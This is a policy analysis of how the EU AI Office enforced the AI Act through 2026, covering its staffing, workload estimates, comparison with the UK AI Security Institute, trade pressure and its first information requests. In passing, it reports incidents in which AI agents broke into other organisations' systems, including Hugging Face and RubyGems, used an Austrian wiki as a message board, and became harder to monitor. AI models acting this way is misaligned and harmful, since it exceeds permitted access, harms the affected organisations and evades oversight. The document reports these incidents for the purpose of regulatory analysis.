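The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel in June 2026 for two-year terms. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they have experience in areas such as frontier AI and technical auditing. The panel gives the Office expertise it would struggle to hire, but little working time. If each member gave two weeks a year, the panel would add about as much labour as three full-time employees, and the Office would share that with national authorities, which the panel also advises.

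The new lead scientific adviser is Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says he will support model testing and evaluation, but also work on innovation and adoption.

Contractors may add more capacity. In 2025 the Office launched a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help with assessing the risks of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute lists its six parts:

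- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyber offence, meaning the use of a model to attack computer systems
- loss of control over a model
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks
- software and infrastructure for testing models on many different benchmarks

For each of the five risks, the contractors are to run workshops on how harm could occur, build tests, design a standard procedure for assessing the risk and monitor it over time. WiredGov's *Dispatch from Brussels* reports that the €9.08 million for this work also comes from the Digital Europe Programme. If a specialist costs €150,000 a year, that would pay for about 60 years of work, or 20 people for three years, which is a substantial addition to a unit of 38.

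But the Office still needs people who can tell whether a contractor's work is any good. A contractor might test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and the model might fail because the contractor gave it poor tools. An official who can't see this would conclude that the model was safe.

The Commission can also draw on its scientists at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which its Joint Research Centre runs. Roberto Viola, the head of the digital policy department, said in 2024 that the AI Office would work with the platform teams, which have "plenty of experts in algorithms", and with the department's supercomputing branch (Greenacre, 2024, *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the department, and Anthropic has offered it access to the Mythos model.

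Being inside the Commission gives the AI Office an advantage, because it can get help from the Commission's platform teams, while a new agency would have had to arrange such help from outside. But those teams have their own cases against Meta and others, and someone who understands how TikTok selects videos may know nothing about testing whether a model can help people make a weapon.

### The UK institute and the platform team

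The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but has no law to enforce. In August 2025 it said it had about 250 staff, about 90 of them technical. Its initial funding was much larger than the AI Office's, according to Center for Future Generations figures cited by Transformer.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | 145 (July 2026) | About 250 (August 2025) |
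| People closest to model testing | 38 in the AI safety unit | About 90 technical staff |
| Initial funding | €46.5 million | £100 million (about €115 million) |
| Published tests of named models | None apparent | Several since 2024 |
| Can compel a provider to give access | Yes | No |

The UK institute has 90 technical staff, while the AI Office's safety unit has 38 people, most of whom have technical backgrounds. The UK therefore has more than twice as many people for one part of the AI Office's job. Critics sometimes compare the unit's 38 with all 250 of the institute's staff, but this exaggerates the gap because most of the 250 are not technical.

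The institute began publishing test results in 2024, for models including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Office does not appear to have published anything similar, so outsiders have little evidence for judging its technical work. It has less freedom to publish because its findings may become evidence against a company.

The British example also weakens the excuse that governments can't compete with AI companies. The institute can't match their pay either, but it pays more than usual civil service rates, opens many technical roles to nearly all nationalities and avoids much of the normal bureaucracy. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025. The EU could copy much of this without changing the AI Act, although it would have to make exceptions to some of its staff rules.

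The AI Office can also be compared with the Commission's platform team. In early 2024, the Commission was building a team of more than 100 people to enforce the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest tech companies. Virkkunen later promised that the team for the Digital Services Act alone would reach 200 by the end of 2025.

If it did, the platform team has about eight people for each of the 24 companies on the Commission's list. The AI Office's two units have fewer than two and a half people for each model provider, assuming there are about 30 providers. Many of those providers are small and need little attention, so the real difference is smaller. But even with more people and more experience, the platform team took 19 to 28 months from opening a case to issuing a fine.

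### A rough estimate of the workload

How many people the Office needs depends mainly on how many models it should test and how thoroughly. The estimate below uses the official staff figure for the safety unit. The other numbers are assumptions, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it:

- There are 30 providers: the signatories of the code of practice (27 in September 2025 according to Transformer, though Gardhouse and colleagues count 24), Meta, and a few others. Ten of them make models with systemic risk.
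- Each of these ten releases three such models a year, which makes 30 models.
- A full evaluation takes ten people ten weeks, or 100 staff-weeks. This allows two specialists for each of the five risks in the tender.
- Reading the provider's own safety documents and asking follow-up questions takes six staff-weeks per model.
- The unit follows up 20 incident reports or alerts a year, at six staff-weeks each.
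- Three quarters of the unit's 38 people work on cases, for 40 weeks a year. That gives 1,140 staff-weeks. The others manage the unit, write guidance or work with foreign institutes.

| Work | Staff-weeks a year |
|---|---|
| Reading documents for 30 models | 180 |
| Following up 20 incidents or alerts | 120 |
| Fully evaluating 30 models | 3,000 |
| Total | 3,300 |
| Available | 1,140 |

After the reading and the follow-up, the unit would have 840 staff-weeks left, enough for eight full evaluations a year. It would need about 110 people to evaluate all 30 models. Adding the present compliance unit would bring the total to about 144, not far from Pour Demain's figure of 160, though that may be a coincidence.

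The number of models the unit could evaluate depends heavily on how many people each evaluation needs and for how long. The unit could evaluate 28 of the 30 models if each took five people six weeks, but only four if each took twenty people ten weeks. New staff would help less than one might expect. If half of the 38 proposed posts went to the safety unit, it could do six more full evaluations a year.

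The average also hides a shortage of particular specialists. Virkkunen told Parliament that many of the unit's technical staff have a background in cybersecurity. If only three of the technical staff can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the unit can't run two such tests at once, however many cybersecurity experts it has.

Legal work would also limit how many cases the Office could run. The compliance unit's 34 people also write guidance and help national authorities, and the Office has had more AI systems to supervise since the AI omnibus. Suppose half of the unit's staff could work on cases against model providers, and each case took five people two years, which is roughly how long cases take under the Digital Services Act. The unit could then run three cases at a time.

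### Can the Office manage with fewer people?

The Office doesn't have to do all the testing itself, because providers of models with systemic risk must test their own models. These providers have far more engineers and computing power than any regulator. Similarly, medicines regulators mostly review trials that drug companies have run and paid for.

Relying on companies' own tests saves a lot of work, but a company can choose tests that its model is likely to pass. The Office would need to notice missing tests and repeat some of those the company ran. If it carried out eight evaluations a year, any given model would have about a one in four chance of being checked. That might discourage companies from faking results, but it would do less to expose honest mistakes.

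The Office could also ask providers for the results of tests by outside groups, such as METR or the UK institute, but those groups may have tested for a different purpose. A British report on whether a model can hack a company network would not establish whether the provider had met its duties under the AI Act, and the provider could challenge the group's methods in court.

The Office's best option is probably to select a few cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement and that the Office should concentrate them on the few providers with the most capable models. Her figure is about half the official 72, perhaps because it counts only one of the two units. If all 72 worked on five companies, each would get about 14 people, more than the platform team has per company. Touzet also warned against neglecting biological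 risks just because no visible incident had occurred yet.

Under this approach, cases like the Seattle company's would get little attention. A misread decimal comma in an ordinary model would rank low on any list of systemic risks, and no other authority could step in. The Lyon company and its patients would have to rely on a short letter from Brussels, which might not be enough.

A small team can manage a short letter requesting information. The Office sent its first requests three weeks after its powers began, and Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. A few officials can write one set of questions for all providers, spot a missing copyright policy and identify answers that need a closer look. They can also run standard automated tests on many models, particularly once the contractors deliver their software.

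A team of this size can't evaluate every important model around the time of its release, or develop its own tests for every serious risk while also running several long cases. It would also struggle with overlapping emergencies. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. On the assumptions above, full evaluations of one model from each company would have occupied 20 of the safety unit's roughly 28 caseworkers for the next ten weeks.

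## Is the Commission willing and independent enough to use its powers?

The Commission, not the AI Office, decides whether to fine OpenAI or order it to withdraw GPT-5, and doubling the Office's staff would not change that. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and tries to build up Europe's own AI industry, so a company might escape a fine for reasons unrelated to its case. In the first four months after its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the Commission demanded information from more than 30 companies but announced no evaluation, formal proceedings, order or fine.

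### Who would decide a case against OpenAI

The AI Office is part of a department that answers to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, who has to both enforce the AI Act and help European AI companies catch up with American ones. A large fine would normally need the agreement of the commissioners as a group, including those responsible for trade and industry.

The EU treaties require the Commission to be independent and forbid commissioners from taking instructions from any government. France, for example, could not lawfully order it to drop a case against Mistral. But the treaties do not make parts of the Commission independent of each other, so the trade commissioner can ask colleagues to postpone a fine until a tariff negotiation ends.

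In September 2025, trade policy delayed a Commission decision to fine Google over its advertising technology. Reuters reported that the fine was on hold while the EU waited for the United States to cut tariffs on European cars, and that Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, had objected to it. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later. The case shows that the Commission's responsibility for trade policy can conflict with its role as an enforcer in practice.

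Trade concerns and industrial policy can bias enforcement in opposite directions. If OpenAI and Mistral both failed to document a model, the Commission might be lenient with OpenAI to avoid a trade dispute, or with Mistral because Europe has few companies like it. An American provider could then accuse the Commission of protectionism while a safety group accused it of cowardice, and both could be right, though about different cases.

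Being part of the Commission also gives the AI Office some protection. If the US retaliated over a fine, the Commission could respond with tariffs of its own, which the director of an independent agency could not do. This helps only if the commissioners support the Office, and Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, evidently doesn't assume they will. He told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the Commission must give the Office "political backing" as well as resources and expertise. Parliament can question the commissioners and, by a two-thirds majority, dismiss them all, but it can't make them open a case.

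### Pressure from Washington and from companies

American pressure on the EU's digital rules grew soon after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. In April, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August, Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries with digital taxes or regulations.

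The threats became more specific late in the year. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, came to Brussels in November and linked lower tariffs on steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules. After the Commission fined X in December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral as a possible target. The State Department also barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had overseen the Digital Services Act and the AI Act, from entering the United States.

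In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission to suspend the Act's main obligations for two years. Their request covered the duties for model providers, which were due to begin a month later.

In public, the Commission refused nearly all of this. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told the companies there would be "no stop the clock" and "no pause". When Trump threatened tariffs in August, the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate on its own territory. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called Lutnick's proposal blackmail.

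The Commission let the duties for model providers begin on schedule in August 2025, but in November it proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The main reason it gave was that the technical standards companies needed were late. That may have been the real reason, but the proposal also gave companies much of what they had asked for.

The omnibus is nevertheless fairly good evidence that the Commission did not want to avoid enforcing the model rules. It could have proposed postponing its own powers over OpenAI along with everything else it proposed to delay, but it left them to start on 2 August 2026 and asked for more authority over systems like ChatGPT.

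The pressure continued in 2026, when Trump called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", according to Uuk's newsletter of 6 October. Virkkunen acknowledged American resistance to international rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own. The newsletter also summarises New York Times reporting that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. They were hesitating over new regulation, but fining an American company could cause similar harm.

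The EU also depends on the companies it regulates. McNeil describes its reliance on American software as a weakness that the EU now recognises, and ranks it a distant third in AI behind the United States and China. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June had already shown how quickly European developers could lose access to a model. The Commission therefore has to consider that a dispute with Washington could lead to European businesses losing access to models as well as facing higher tariffs.

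#### Has the pressure changed any decisions?

The fines under the Digital Services Act offer some evidence that the Commission is cautious with American companies. By early December 2026, it had fined three companies a total of €870 million, of which €750 million was for AliExpress and Temu, both Chinese-owned. X, the only American company fined, received the smallest fine, and Meta's case is still open. But three fines are too few to establish a pattern, and they were for different breaches.

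The Commission's record in competition law suggests that it is willing to act against American technology companies. McNeil reports that the EU imposed billions of euros in fines on big technology companies in the last week of July 2026, and that recent antitrust fines on American companies had irked Trump. The Commission would be unlikely to have imposed those fines days before it gained new powers over OpenAI and Anthropic if it were simply afraid of Washington. But it has enforced competition law for decades, and may be less confident about enforcing the AI Act, which it has never tested in court.

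### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers on Monday 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The date fits an interview Virkkunen gave two days later for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which she said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

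Some accounts date the requests to 29 August or 1 September, probably because the Commission kept talking about them. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report, mentions a LinkedIn post by Virkkunen on the weekend of 29 August and a Commission statement on 1 September, neither of which was a new round of requests.

The Commission has said that it contacted more than 30 companies, but it has not published their names. Its spokesman said they were in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 26 August).

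The Commission sent two sets of formal questions. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received the set on copyright and transparency. Virkkunen said the Commission had approached developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright.

The other set covered safety and security, and went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission has not said how many. According to Virkkunen, it wanted to know:

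- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

These are sensible questions, because the answers would help to show which companies had serious safety procedures and which had only written policies.

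The requests were also cautious. Euractiv reports that if a company did not answer, the Commission could send a second request and fine the company if it ignored that too. Articles 91 and 101 of the Act do not mention a second request, so the Commission seems to have chosen to give companies another chance, perhaps because many were receiving such a letter for the first time.

Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent requests to every provider in August because it had been in close dialogue with some of them. Cornelißen, citing Agence Europe, adds that most requests went to companies that were not yet talking informally to the AI Office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic received any. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had just broken into other organisations' systems, may therefore have avoided a formal request because they were already cooperating.

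### How the Commission heard about the break-ins

Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its models on 31 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Senior Commission officials responded that day by saying developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission could not yet compel either company to answer questions, because its powers began two days later.

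Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from "a company blog post" and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Yicai. But Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the attack under the AI Act. If that notice arrived before the blog post, Benifei was wrong about this incident.

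The criticism fits an earlier incident better. In May, OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software to programmers. Cornelißen reports that the public learned of this only on 11 September, when researchers published their findings. According to Soares, the Commission later admitted that OpenAI had never submitted the incident report the Act required. The Act makes the Commission depend on companies to report such incidents.

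In another case, OpenAI did file a report but may have been late. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and Cornelißen cites a report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box", which suggests the Commission wanted more detail about what OpenAI planned to change.

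### From the threat of a recall to formal questions

On 11 September a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was time for providers "to get their house in order" and that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that companies reduce risks. In extreme cases, he added, "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

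The Act already gave the Commission the powers Regnier described, but Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The threat was vague, because the Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could avoid a market restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to a different model. Pandit thought the Commission should focus on preventing the next incident, perhaps by requiring a provider to restrict a model's internet access until it had solved its safety problems.

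In her State of the Union speech on 16 September, von der Leyen instead said she would bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed slowing development so that safety research could catch up. Such a meeting would be proper, but the Commission's president would be asking for cooperation from companies that her own officials might soon have to fine.

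Asked about Amodei's proposal, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. But Axel Voss, a member of Parliament from von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods were too slow for AI.

In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the incidents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the demand on 12 October, and Virkkunen discussed the requests at a summit in Dublin. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the AI Office had found that the documents the companies provided voluntarily were insufficient.

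According to Uuk's newsletter of 24 November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission sent these requests about ten weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, which is slow for written questions about a known incident. It could have sent them on 3 August, the first working day after its powers began, and continued its informal talks while it waited for the answers.

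Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Press reports about the Commission's October requests name only OpenAI and Anthropic. The incidents appear similar, so the Commission should have a good reason if it did not question Google too.

### The enforcement record to 6 December 2026

The Commission has used one of its main powers over model providers so far.

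| Power | Use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Request for information | More than 30 companies in August; OpenAI and Anthropic in October |
| Evaluation of a model | None announced |
| Formal proceedings | None opened |
| Binding commitments | None announced |
| Order to change, restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | None announced |

The Commission does not have to announce an evaluation, so it could have tested a model without saying so. This is unlikely for OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson told Bloomberg in early December that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

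ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since at least 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Its findings could help the AI Office, but ENISA cannot enforce the rules on general-purpose models, so these tests cannot replace an evaluation under Article 92.

The record may change soon. On 4 December, Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them in December or January. The Commission has not confirmed the plan.

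### Caution or reluctance?

The Commission's pace so far is close to its pace under the Digital Services Act. It opened its first case under that law, against X, in December 2023, less than four months after the duties for the largest platforms began. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by January, it will have taken four to six months from the start of the AI Office's powers. But the AI Office had an additional year before then to talk to providers, so observers might have expected it to move faster.

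The Commission also has a legal reason to be careful. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagreed in October about whether the Act covered the two July incidents, because both happened during tests and the Act exempts most research. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. The Act regulates products, and most of its concepts assume that a company has put something on the market.

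The Commission takes a broad view of the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, telling Soares that it applies to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could use this argument to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A court might agree, but if the Commission lost its first case, other providers could refuse to discuss anything that happened before release. Spending a few more months on the evidence would be worthwhile if it made such a defeat less likely.

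The missing RubyGems report is harder to excuse. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required, so it would not need to test a model to establish the basic facts. OpenAI could argue that the duty did not cover a model in testing, but the Commission has an answer if it believes what it told Soares about a model's whole lifecycle. OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish an omission from May because its power to impose fines began only in August. The Commission could reasonably answer that the report was still missing after 2 August.

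A modest fine for failing to report would show every provider that it has to inform the Commission before researchers or journalists do. It would also be much easier to defend in court than a decision that OpenAI had misjudged the risks of an experimental model. The Commission may have a good reason for not opening a case about this, such as a plan to include it in a larger one, but it has not given a reason publicly.

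Some of its critics want it to go much further. Uuk wrote that information requests were a necessary first step but "not enough to enforce the AI Act". In November, the think tanks The Future Society and Pour Demain, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the requests by using the rest of the Act's powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what providers declare about themselves, including how much computing power they use.

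Their point about verification is more convincing. A company that has lost control of a model may not understand what went wrong, so even an honest answer could be mistaken. The Commission had reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic before testing their models, but if their replies leave important gaps, more questions would be a poor substitute for an evaluation.

The Commission's record looks more like slow supervision than a refusal to enforce. It asked informally, found the answers insufficient, made formal demands and is now reportedly preparing proceedings, which is the order it had said it would follow. There is no public evidence that American pressure has delayed a case under the AI Act, but outsiders would find such a delay hard to detect because the commissioners deliberate in private and a case postponed for trade reasons would look much like one that needed more work.

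Opening proceedings would be limited evidence of the Commission's independence, because it can let a case run for years, as it has with Meta under the Digital Services Act, without much risk of American retaliation over a fine. Its independence will be easier to judge once the AI Office has a decision against an American provider ready to adopt, especially if the EU is in trade talks with Washington at the time.
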